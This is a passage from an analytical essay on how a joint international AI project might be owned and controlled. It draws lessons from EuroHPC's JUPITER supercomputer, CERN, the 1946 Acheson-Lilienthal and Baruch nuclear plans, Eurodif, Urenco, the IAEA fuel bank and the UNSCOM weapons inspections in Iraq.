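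The closest EuroHPC comes to a command power is an emergency clause. At the Union's request, the executive director must grant direct access for crisis management, or for cases the Union considers essential to its security and defence. The hosting entity's staff would still have to carry out the order.

### JUPITER, from its budget to a user's hours

JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany, is the first European machine to reach one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second. It had a maximum budget of €500 million, according to the European Commission. The EU provided half, and the German federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia a quarter each. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) owns the whole machine, according to its *JUPITER* (2025).

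EuroHPC selected Jülich as host in June 2022. Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *FugakuNEXT 11th Application Seminar* (2025) dates the call for bids to January 2023, the contract to October 2023, early access for researchers to October 2024 and the first full exaflop to November 2025. Going from the choice of host to full performance took nearly three and a half years, even with friendly governments and an experienced centre. A body that needed a joint AI facility quickly would probably have to take over existing data centres.

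According to Bode's *JUPITER and its applications*, the centre has about 340 employees, 225 of them scientists. The staff also work on other machines and research. JUPITER's main part has about 6,000 nodes (individual computers), each with four Nvidia chips. If all 24,000 chips ran without a break, they would supply about 210 million chip-hours a year, or 105 million each for the Union and Germany. Maintenance makes the real total somewhat lower.

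Suppose a university group in Lisbon wants to train a language model on JUPITER. It would go through these steps.

1. The group applies to the Extreme Scale programme, which covers JUPITER and three other machines. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* lists closing dates of 27 April and 19 October for 2026.
2. Technical experts check that the software can run on the machine, and scientific reviewers judge the project's excellence, likely impact and plan of work. According to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025), this takes six months.
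3. If the group succeeds, it receives between 100,000 and 3 million node-hours to use within 12 months. The minimum comes to 400,000 chip-hours, equivalent to the whole of JUPITER for about 17 hours, or 0.4% of the Union's yearly half.
4. Jülich's staff set up the accounts, and its scheduling software puts the group's jobs in a queue.

EuroHPC decides who receives the Union's computing hours, but Jülich's employees and software start the jobs. The reviewers' criteria do not include how dangerous the finished model might be. JUPITER's chips are from the same generation as the H100. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume for the H100, even the minimum allocation could train a model with 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. JUPITER would be far too small for MacAskill's AGI project, because the entire machine would take about 16 months to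 reach his 10²⁷ FLOP limit.

Germany allocates its half of JUPITER's computing time through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of three national computing centres. One German competition offered about 15 million chip-hours (AIwire, 2025), which is a seventh of Germany's yearly share, or 26 days' use of the whole machine. In November 2025, the Lamarr Institute's *JUPITER selects first AI projects* (2025) announced the first ten winners, all teams in Germany.

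EuroHPC can also give preferential access to projects it considers strategic. OpenEuroLLM (2025), which is building open European language models, announced in December 2025 that it was the first AI project to receive such access at several centres. It got more than 10 million chip-hours across JUPITER and three other machines.

Germany could in theory keep the Lisbon group out and use all the computing hours itself. The Joint Undertaking owns every chip, but the chips are in a German building and German employees hold the administrator passwords. The Joint Undertaking could sue under the hosting agreement, and the Commission could suspend EU funding. Both remedies are slow, and they work mainly because Germany has too much at stake in the EU to defy its highest court over a supercomputer. The foreign shareholders of a French uranium plant had no such court to turn to when France withheld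 the plant's output, and an AI body that included the United States and China would not have one either.

The host's position also strengthens over time. The board may transfer the machine to the hosting entity no earlier than five years after it passes its acceptance test, and the hosting entity pays only its remaining value. A state can leave the Joint Undertaking on six months' notice. It stays bound by earlier obligations, and the Joint Undertaking would presumably still own any machine there, but the machine would still have to be physically retrieved.

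### Dependence on American chips

EuroHPC is jointly owned, but it still depends on the companies that make its chips. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counts 30,324 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) in the machines then in operation, all from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Another 27,104 were on the way, all from Nvidia.

JUPITER's planned European component is much smaller. Slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre describe a section with about 2,600 Rhea1 processors from the French company SiPearl. It would provide just over 5 petaflops, about half a percent of the Nvidia section's exaflop. The Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor rather than an AI chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it.

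The United States can restrict spare parts, software updates and future chip purchases for Jülich, though it cannot easily remove the chips already there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let ten EU members, including Germany, import advanced AI chips fairly freely and limited sales to the other 17, including Poland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. If it had lasted, EuroHPC might have had to choose host countries based partly on their status under the rule, even if its board preferred others.

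Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC must consider security of supply over a machine's whole life when it selects a supplier, and its board may restrict bidders on security grounds. These powers would be useful against a risky supplier when a good alternative exists, but in late 2026, refusing American AI chip designs would mean accepting a much weaker machine. EuroHPC's dependence on these designs would become more serious if future chips needed regular American licences.

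### The rules for AI gigafactories

Since January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) has also allowed EuroHPC to support AI gigafactories, which are much larger sites for developing and running very large AI models. The European Parliament's December 2025 text, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), set a minimum of more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The definition that governments adopted has no number, but the preamble gives an expected minimum of three to four times as many processors as in the most powerful existing EuroHPC sites. That would mean 72,000 to 96,000 if JUPITER is the baseline.

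The new rules change ownership, access and control.

| | High-end supercomputer, such as JUPITER | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| What the Union pays | Up to 50% of purchase and running costs | Up to 17% of investment in the computing infrastructure, and none of the running costs |
| Who pays the rest | The host state, sometimes with partners | One or more states at least match the Union, and a consortium pays the remainder |
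| What EuroHPC owns | The whole machine | The part the Union paid for, for at least five years |
| Who operates it | A national computing centre | An entity chosen by the consortium |
| The Union's computing time | Up to 50% | Up to 17% |

The consortium may include private companies, and probably will in most cases. If the Union and the states each pay 17%, together they get 34% of the computing time and the consortium gets 66%. The Union can also buy computing time in advance instead of owning a share, which would make it a large customer with some special rights.

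Under the regulation, the consortium keeps "management and operational autonomy". The Commission and the states that contribute public money sit on a separate governance body, which must approve three kinds of decision in advance: access for foreign organisations that might raise security concerns, major changes to the site's ownership, finances or location, and significant changes to its strategic purpose. The list does not include starting or stopping a training run. Each hosting agreement must also provide for "scrutiny and control" by the Union, so negotiators could add a power to stop a run, but they do not have to.

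Other clauses deal with foreign influence. The organisation that represents the consortium must be headquartered in the EU and controlled by people or companies established there. EuroHPC can exclude companies from other countries on security grounds, but in principle not those from a country that has signed a cooperation agreement. Chip suppliers may join a consortium, subject to stronger rules on conflicts of interest. An American chipmaker could therefore supply a gigafactory and also belong to its consortium, a double role much like the one European governments disliked in Comsat.

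The 2026 amendment also removed the requirement that EuroHPC's supercomputers "focus on civilian applications", and the board must now set rules for security projects that use gigafactories. Military work would probably bring security vetting and closed areas on the site, and the host state's agencies would be the obvious choice to manage both.

### CERN's staff and its two host states

CERN's staff is much more international than EuroHPC's because CERN itself employs the people who run its accelerators. It had 25 member states by mid-2025 and has about 2,700 staff. Its 1953 convention forbids the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government, as Article 100 of the UN Charter does for UN officials. Each member state has one vote on the governing council, but contributions depend on national income. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total.

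Another 12,000 or so scientists use CERN but work for universities and institutes elsewhere. They build much of the experimental equipment and analyse the results. This resembles secondment but is much less risky, because CERN's own staff operate the accelerators. If a government recalled its physicists, an experiment might lose some expertise and equipment, but the accelerators would keep running.

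CERN straddles the border between Switzerland and France and has a separate agreement with each country. Swiss and French officials may not enter its premises without consent, and staff have immunity for their official acts. The host countries still have considerable power over the laboratory. Most of the 27-kilometre tunnel of its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, lies under France, and most of the electricity comes from the French grid. In late 2022, during Europe's energy crisis, CERN voluntarily ended its yearly run two weeks early to save power, though France could also have cut the supply.

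Either host could stop the collider, but neither could run it alone, because the particle beam has to pass through every part of the ring. In an AI project, though, chips divided between two countries can work separately. If one host left, the project would lose only the chips in that country, but the departing government could keep using them, along with any model stored there. A second site therefore protects an AI project against a shutdown but also gives a second government the chance to take the model.

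### The end of CERN's agreement with Russia

Russian institutes took part in CERN under a cooperation agreement, and the Russian government was an observer at the CERN council, but Russia was never a member. The council suspended Russia's observer status within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and announced in June that it intended to let the agreement lapse. The agreement expired on 30 November 2024, and about 500 scientists affiliated with Russian institutes lost their access.

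CERN's council excluded people by employer rather than nationality. A Russian physicist at an Italian university could stay, so some scientists moved to institutes abroad. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation near Moscow in which Russia is the dominant member. Ukraine objected to this exception.

CERN's staff may not take instructions from governments, but governments make up its council and can decide who takes part. CERN's scientific purpose did not protect Russian researchers from exclusion, though it probably made the process slower and gentler, since the council waited more than two years for its agreement with Russia to run out. Exclusion was also easier because Russia was not a full member. To expel a full member, the council would have needed a two-thirds majority and a finding that the state had failed to meet its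 obligations.

CERN could safely wait because its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so the departing scientists took few secrets with them. A laboratory building advanced AI could hardly give engineers from a hostile state two more years of access.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. In the New York Times in 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested a publicly funded international research effort. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a highly secure body that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a European-led laboratory that like-minded countries could join, and the European Commission described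 its planned gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI".

Most of the proposed institutions would struggle to recruit. Physicists come to CERN because no other collider is as powerful, and many would accept a modest salary to work there. AI engineers can already work for companies that have far more chips than JUPITER and pay far more than a public laboratory could. MAGIC would avoid this problem if its ban on other projects worked, because the best engineers would have nowhere else to build advanced AI. That gives MAGIC the best chance of hiring them, but the ban also makes it the plan that governments are least likely to accept.

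The plans differ more on security clearance. An open laboratory like CERN has little need for it, because it intends to publish its results. MAGIC would have to protect its model weights from spies, so someone would have to vet its staff. International organisations usually depend on national governments for this. In the EU, for example, member states clear their own nationals for access to classified information. Each government could then block its own citizens from working at MAGIC, and the other members would have to trust its checks. Close allies may accept that, but it is hard to imagine American and Chinese agencies accepting each other's checks.

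An open laboratory doesn't need to vet its staff, because its results are available to everyone. This would suit a laboratory that studied how to make AI reliable, but it would defeat the purpose of one meant to keep a dangerous model out of most people's hands. A mixed laboratory could publish its safety research and keep the model's weights in a closed section, whose staff would still need clearance.

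Host control is the hardest problem. EuroHPC spreads its machines across Europe, but a very large training run needs many chips with extremely fast connections, which favours a few big sites. A gigafactory may be spread over several countries, provided it works as a single technical system and at least one site is large enough to qualify on its own. If the other countries left, the host of that site would still have a machine that could train large models, while the hosts of smaller sites might not.

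The best available design would probably combine EuroHPC's legal ownership of the hardware with CERN's practice of employing its own operators. The host could still cut the power or send in the police, but it could not order the operators to change what the machine was running, because they would not be its employees. The gigafactories move away from both models, since EuroHPC will own at most a small part of each and the consortium will choose the operators.

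## Nuclear plants under international ownership

EuroHPC can leave a machine it owns in Germany because no other member expects Germany to turn it against them. In 1946 American officials had to design joint ownership for plants that could make atomic bombs, and their main fear was that a country would use the plants on its territory against others. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how to prevent an atomic arms race. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international body that would own and operate every dangerous plant in the world.

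Governments have founded two jointly owned uranium enrichment companies, Eurodif and Urenco, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now owns a small store of reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in most reactors and, at high concentrations, in bombs. These cases give some idea of how much control international ownership gives when the host state disagrees.

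### An authority to run the dangerous plants

Lilienthal's group did not think inspection alone could work. The same plants make material for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Inspection would also require a great many inspectors, and the group expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as police.

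The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would mine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium and do all research on atomic explosives. These activities would be illegal for anyone else, whatever their purpose, so an inspector who found an enrichment plant that did not belong to the Authority would not need to establish what it was for.

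Governments and companies could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel (uranium or plutonium treated to make it unsuitable for bombs). The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one of these stations might need two or three years to make a few weapons. This part of the plan depended on a technique that nobody had still demonstrated 25 years later.

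The Authority would recruit its staff from many countries. The engineers who designed its reactors would also inspect national reactors, so they would know at least as much as the people running them. The consultants hoped the Authority's research would attract people who would not join an agency that only did inspections, much as CERN's collider attracts physicists.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was vague about who would direct the Authority. Some organ of the UN, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. If the Authority suspected a secret plant, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to open the site. The court could not have forced entry, but no government could have blocked the request by withholding its vote, as the United States or China could under MIRI's draft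 treaty.

### Plants on both sides

The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend its property, because a UN guard at a plant would be "little more than a token" against the army of the country around it. The charter would instead protect against seizure by distributing the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one state seized those on its territory, others could seize similar ones on theirs.

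How much protection this gives depends on timing. In *The Baruch Plan*, the speech presenting the US proposal to the UN, Baruch (1946) estimated that a state could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. If the other states also needed 12 months, and took two months to notice the seizure and decide to take over their own plants, the first state would have a two-month lead.

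| Situation | Seizing state's first bomb | Other states' first bomb | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others have similar plants | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| The same, but secret preparation has halved the seizing state's work | Month 6 | Month 14 | 8 months |
| Others have no plants | Month 12 | After several years | Years |

Balance therefore removes most of the advantage of a sudden seizure but much less of the advantage of a planned one. It also does little for a country with no plants, which would have to rely on an ally that had some.

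The plan was weakest in its early years. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, at Oak Ridge and Hanford, along with the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* acknowledges that other nations had no security except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. They would gain more only as the Authority built plants on their territory. In a passage other governments could also read, the report presents this delay to Americans as an advantage, because if the arrangement broke down halfway, the United States would still have the plants, the bombs and the experience.

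### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on explosives research, and the distribution of plants around the world, but he loosened the ownership requirement. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and uranium ore would come under its "dominion", a word that left room for private mines. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and a mining engineer on his own team doubted that the Authority could manage every deposit.

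His larger change was to add punishment. He wanted the treaty to set swift and certain penalties for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Acheson and Lilienthal had opposed this. They saw their plan as a warning system that would give other states time to act, and they thought a promise of automatic punishment was unworkable, since punishing a great power would mean war with or without a Security Council vote.

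Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Until the treaty was ratified, the United States would disclose only what the negotiators needed to understand its proposals.

### Soviet objections to an American majority

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed this order. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed that states ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had, within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. The convention provided for no international plants, staff or inspectors.

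Moscow objected mainly that the Authority would be American in practice. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan in October 1946 as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Gromyko developed the point at the UN Security Council on 5 March 1947 (*Security Council official records, 2nd year*, 1947). He argued that the majority in the control body could make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill, and he said the Soviet Union would not hand such a body the fate of its economy.

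This was propaganda, but also a reasonable reading of the plan. Lilienthal's group had calculated that the plants making fuel for the safe reactors would generate about as much power as those reactors. About half of all atomic electricity would therefore have come from an international monopoly, so the Authority's board could have affected Soviet industry as well as Soviet weapons. The commission's vote on Baruch's plan suggested how such a board might divide. The commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune's report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

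The majority tried to meet the objection. In its second report, in September 1947, the commission proposed that the Authority should own materials and plants only as a trustee for the member states. The treaty, not the Authority, would set the rules for distributing them between countries.

The Soviet government also shifted its position slightly, on inspection but not ownership. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes archival documents in which Molotov reported in November 1946 that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting international control. He suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. Soviet negotiators later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but they never accepted resident inspectors or an Authority that owned the plants.

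The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block a treaty meant to limit its veto. Talks continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Gromyko concluded forty years later, in a passage the Wilson Center quotes, that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew Truman would not give up his. Truman had written privately to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

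The failure is poor evidence about whether an international staff could run a dangerous plant, because nobody got far enough to try. It is better evidence that, in bargaining, a state that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept a system in which its rival starts with all the plants. China might reason the same way about a joint AI project led by the United States.

### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

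France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to build an enrichment plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. The company was jointly owned, but France supplied the enrichment process, which it kept secret from its partners, and French engineers ran the plant. The partners put in money and were entitled to a share of the output.

Sweden left Eurodif in 1974, and in 1975 the Shah's government in Iran took over its 10% stake. Iran held the stake through a 40% share in a holding company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards building the plant, and another $180 million in 1977. A tenth of the plant's full output would have fuelled about nine large reactors.

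After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. Eurodif demanded compensation and in October 1979 obtained a French court order freezing the money France owed Iran on the loan. The plant began production the same year. When Iran later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused.

The quarrel lasted more than a decade. France repaid $330 million in November 1986 and a similar sum in December 1987, while groups close to Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon. The two governments reached a final settlement at the end of 1991, which brought the total to about $1.6 billion. By then American prices were about two and a half times their 1975 level, so in real terms Iran got back less than it had lent. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but never received any enriched uranium. In December 2006 the UN Security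 Council froze the foreign assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation, which held the shares. The plant closed in 2012.

Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif to explain why their country must enrich uranium at home. The case is less clear than they suggest, because Iran broke its contracts first. It also had no working power reactor until 2011, so the refusal to deliver enriched uranium left no Iranian power station without fuel. Italy, Spain and Belgium, which remained on good terms with France, got what they had paid for. But Iran's shares made no difference, because French courts controlled the money and French staff controlled the plant. Iran could bargain over a refund but could not obtain the uranium.

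### Urenco's three governments

Urenco divides power much more evenly. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to combine their work. The British government owns a third of the company, the Dutch government another third, and two German utilities the rest.

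The company's managers run the business, and its national subsidiaries employ the operators. A Joint Committee of the three governments sits above them. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The committee deals with security, safeguards, exports of technology and changes of ownership, but does not run the plants. In the late 1970s the Dutch government, which held a third of the company, delayed a contract to supply uranium to Brazil that both its partners wanted. It sought stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazilian reactors would produce.

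Urenco is also the closest anyone has come to building the geographic balance that the consultants proposed in 1946. It has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, as well as one in New Mexico. If a founding government seized the plant on its territory, the other two would still have working plants. The motive for spreading out the plants was more commercial than strategic, and the three governments are close allies, so nobody has tested the arrangement.

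The centrifuge designs are protected separately. Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco has owned jointly with the French nuclear industry since 2006, develops and makes the centrifuges. It supplies them to the plants in France and New Mexico as "black boxes", which the operators can run but may not open. The United States and France each signed a treaty with Urenco's three founding states to allow this. A host country could still seize a centrifuge and take it apart, but its engineers would then have to work out how to manufacture copies, which is very hard with such precise machines.

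Urenco adopted much of this caution after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, had hired him in 1972. Dutch officials had given him only a limited clearance, but in late 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo translating documents on an advanced German centrifuge, and he took papers home. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with the designs and a list of suppliers, and led the enrichment programme that made uranium for Pakistan's bombs. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not been properly summoned.

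Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Iran had been unable to get enriched uranium from one European consortium, and its first centrifuges at Natanz were based on designs Khan stole from another in the Netherlands.

None of Urenco's voting rules could have stopped Khan. The Joint Committee had to approve official exports unanimously, but a small firm two steps below it decided where he worked. The safety of British and German secrets therefore depended on how well the Dutch vetted a subcontractor's employee. A joint AI laboratory with contractors in nine countries would depend on the vetting in all nine.

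### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank is the closest existing case of an international organisation owning nuclear material on a member's territory. It insures countries against a cut-off in fuel supply like the one Iran complained of. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered $50 million for the bank if governments gave $100 million more. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan did so. The agency's Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015.

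The IAEA owns the uranium, enough to fill one large reactor once. It arrived in late 2019 in 60 steel cylinders, 32 from the French company Orano and 28 from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company. A Kazatomprom subsidiary, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, operates the store with its own workers. Kazakhstan is responsible under national law for the store's safety and for guarding it. IAEA inspectors check the material, but the agency has no guards to defend it.

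Suppose a country with one power station loses its supplier in a political quarrel. It would get fuel from the bank as follows.

1. The country asks the IAEA's Director General for uranium and shows that it cannot buy any on the market or from another government.
2. The agency confirms that the country has a full safeguards agreement in force, that inspectors have found no diversion of material, and that no dispute about its compliance is before the board.
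3. The Director General decides on the request under criteria the board approved in advance, so member states need not vote on each case.
4. The country pays the market price before delivery, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank.
5. Ulba's workers prepare the cylinders, and a train takes them out of Kazakhstan.
6. A commercial plant elsewhere turns the uranium into fuel rods for that type of reactor.

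Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the fifth step depends on its neighbours. The agency signed transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. With two routes, neither country can block a delivery alone. If both refused, the cylinders might be able to cross the Caspian Sea, but the agency would first need agreements with more states.

No country is known to have used the bank, so it is unclear whether these promises would be kept in a crisis. Russia offers a simpler alternative at Angarsk in Siberia, where it keeps about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that it has promised to release at the Director General's request. Russia owns this uranium until it leaves the store, and the agency has only a contract for its release. In Kazakhstan the agency has a contract and also owns the uranium. At both sites, the host country's staff would have to load the uranium onto the train.

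The arrangement also works partly because Kazakhstan has little reason to seize the material. Reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and Kazakhstan is already the world's largest uranium producer, so taking the cylinders would gain it little and damage its good reputation. If an international body kept the most capable AI model in a friendly country, that country would have a much stronger reason to break the same kind of agreement.

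### Uranium plants and data centres

A data centre favours its host state much as an enrichment plant does. The two differ mostly in speed, and these differences leave a partner in a data centre worse off in some respects and better off in one.

Cutting off access to AI takes effect much sooner than cutting off nuclear fuel. Nuclear plants typically refuel every one to two years and can store fuel for longer, so a government in a dispute with its supplier has time to look for another. Computing time cannot be stored, so a partner that uses a model over the internet loses access as soon as the host blocks its account, as happened to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. An AI version of the fuel bank would therefore need idle chips as well as a stored copy of the model, and idle chips are expensive and soon out of date.

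Copying an AI model is also far quicker. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary ten-gigabit connection can move in about 27 minutes. Khan's drawings saved Pakistan years of research, but the country still had to build thousands of centrifuges before it had any enriched uranium. Someone who steals a finished model needs only enough suitable chips to run it, and many companies and governments already have those.

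Geographic balance would work differently for AI than for nuclear plants. In 1946, other states would have had 12 months to respond between the seizure of a plant and the first bomb, whereas a host that seized a data centre might have a dangerous model working the same day. Unlike uranium, however, a model can be copied. If every member state already held a copy, the others could use the model the same day too, and the host would gain no lead by stealing it. But more copies would also give an insider like A. Q. Khan more places to steal the model from.

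The computing power would still need balancing. If the eight allied founders in MacAskill's plan divided their half equally, each would have a sixteenth of the total. A training run that took the United States 100 days on its half would take one of them 800 days, and the eight could match the American speed only by combining their sites. Lilienthal's group would not have called that a strategic balance, although it is much closer to one than the present distribution.

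The most important difference between nuclear plants and data centres may be how easily dangerous work can be told apart from safe work. The 1946 plan relied on an unauthorised enrichment plant being suspicious simply because it existed. A large data centre could serve chatbots in the morning and train a prohibited model on the same chips in the afternoon. An AI authority modelled on the 1946 plan would have to own nearly every large site to make the others conspicuous, and companies now own most large sites. If it owned only a few, it would still need to inspect the rest, and would face the difficulties that led Lilienthal's group to prefer ownership.

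## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, on loan and then employed by the UN

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN relied on inspection without ownership in Iraq, an approach that Lilienthal's group had doubted could work. Two bodies in turn looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM, 1991–1999) borrowed most of its experts from governments. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), employed nearly all of its experts directly. The two bodies had almost the same task and legal powers in the same country, so they allow an unusually close comparison of lent and employed inspectors.

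### A commission of borrowed experts

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 under Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km, and UNSCOM had to inspect sites and oversee their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme, with UNSCOM's help. In an exchange of letters that May, Iraq agreed that inspectors could go anywhere without notice, interview people, copy documents, take samples and photograph sites from the air.

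The UN had few people who knew how to find a hidden weapons programme, and no international inspectorate for such weapons existed. UNSCOM therefore asked governments for experts, and its first team was in Iraq by June. Governments paid the experts' salaries, while UNSCOM covered their travel and daily allowances, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history of both bodies. In 1998 UNSCOM's office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them on loan. Governments had also lent most of the inspectors at its Baghdad centre.

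Experts on loan from governments had UN immunities and reported to UNSCOM's executive chairman, first the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus and, from July 1997, the Australian Richard Butler. The chairman had close to operational control over them, but governments decided whom to send, for how long and whether to send them again. Most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, and newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that earlier teams already knew.

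UNSCOM also borrowed most of its equipment. Member states lent helicopters, vehicles, laboratories and encrypted radios, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane in UN colours free of charge. Iraq's hostile account, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, counts 434 U-2 flights. UNSCOM sometimes sent samples to a single national laboratory and usually kept no part of them in reserve, so nobody could repeat the test when Iraq disputed a result.

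UNSCOM's funding was also insecure. It spent nearly $120 million between 1991 and October 1996, mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and donations. That month, Ekéus warned that it would have to start shutting down in January. It survived because UN-supervised sales of Iraqi oil began at the end of the year, with 0.8% of the revenue set aside for inspections.

In return for this dependence, UNSCOM got people it could not have found elsewhere. Few scientists have made chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and they come from very few states. Many governments sent their best experts in the early years but later tended to send less experienced ones.

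The borrowed experts found a great deal. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). Iraq also declared no biological weapons programme, but in December 1994 Ekéus told the Security Council that he suspected there was one. Eight months later Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan, and Iraq led Ekéus to a farm full of hidden documents. The defection clearly helped, so not everything UNSCOM learned afterwards was due to the borrowed experts.

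### The radio scanners

UNSCOM turned to intelligence work because Iraq was concealing weapons material. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an American inspector and former Marine officer, suggested carrying commercial radio scanners into Iraq, and Ekéus approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors recorded the coded radio traffic of the units that protected Saddam Hussein, because those units also hid the material. UNSCOM sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.

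According to a January 1999 Washington Post report, reproduced in full in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, some of the messages they heard warned weapons sites that inspectors were on their way and told staff what to hide. The translations came too late to help with the inspection in progress, but they were useful for understanding Iraq's methods.

UNSCOM soon lost control of the material it collected. In a September 1996 memo to the director of the CIA, Ekéus complained that inspectors had carried out three collection missions since January but had not seen the data (quoted in Gellman 1999, Washington Post). In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to its National Security Agency. It let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results, and withheld whatever it considered irrelevant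 to UNSCOM's work. American officials said they had passed on everything relevant, but UNSCOM could not check this.

### Antennas in the camera system

UNSCOM's leaders had approved the scanners, but a separate American operation apparently went on without their knowledge. UNSCOM had video cameras at Iraqi weapons and research sites, eventually more than 300, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996 the cameras sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations that American technicians built and maintained.

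In another Washington Post article, published on 2 March 1999, Gellman (1999) reported that the technicians were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications, which planes and satellites have difficulty picking up. His sources were American government employees, who spoke anonymously, and documents about the classified operation. The intercepts were mostly ordinary military traffic of no use to UNSCOM. An American official told him that the United States had wanted an intelligence source that did not depend on a multinational body.

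Americans also held several of the posts from which someone might have noticed or stopped the operation. UNSCOM's director of operations, US Air Force colonel James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the system's designer, an engineer who told UNSCOM very little about it. Washington eventually recalled Moore. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did not tell Ekéus or Butler about the antennas, but it told Duelfer so that headquarters staff would not interfere.

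### Admissions and disputes

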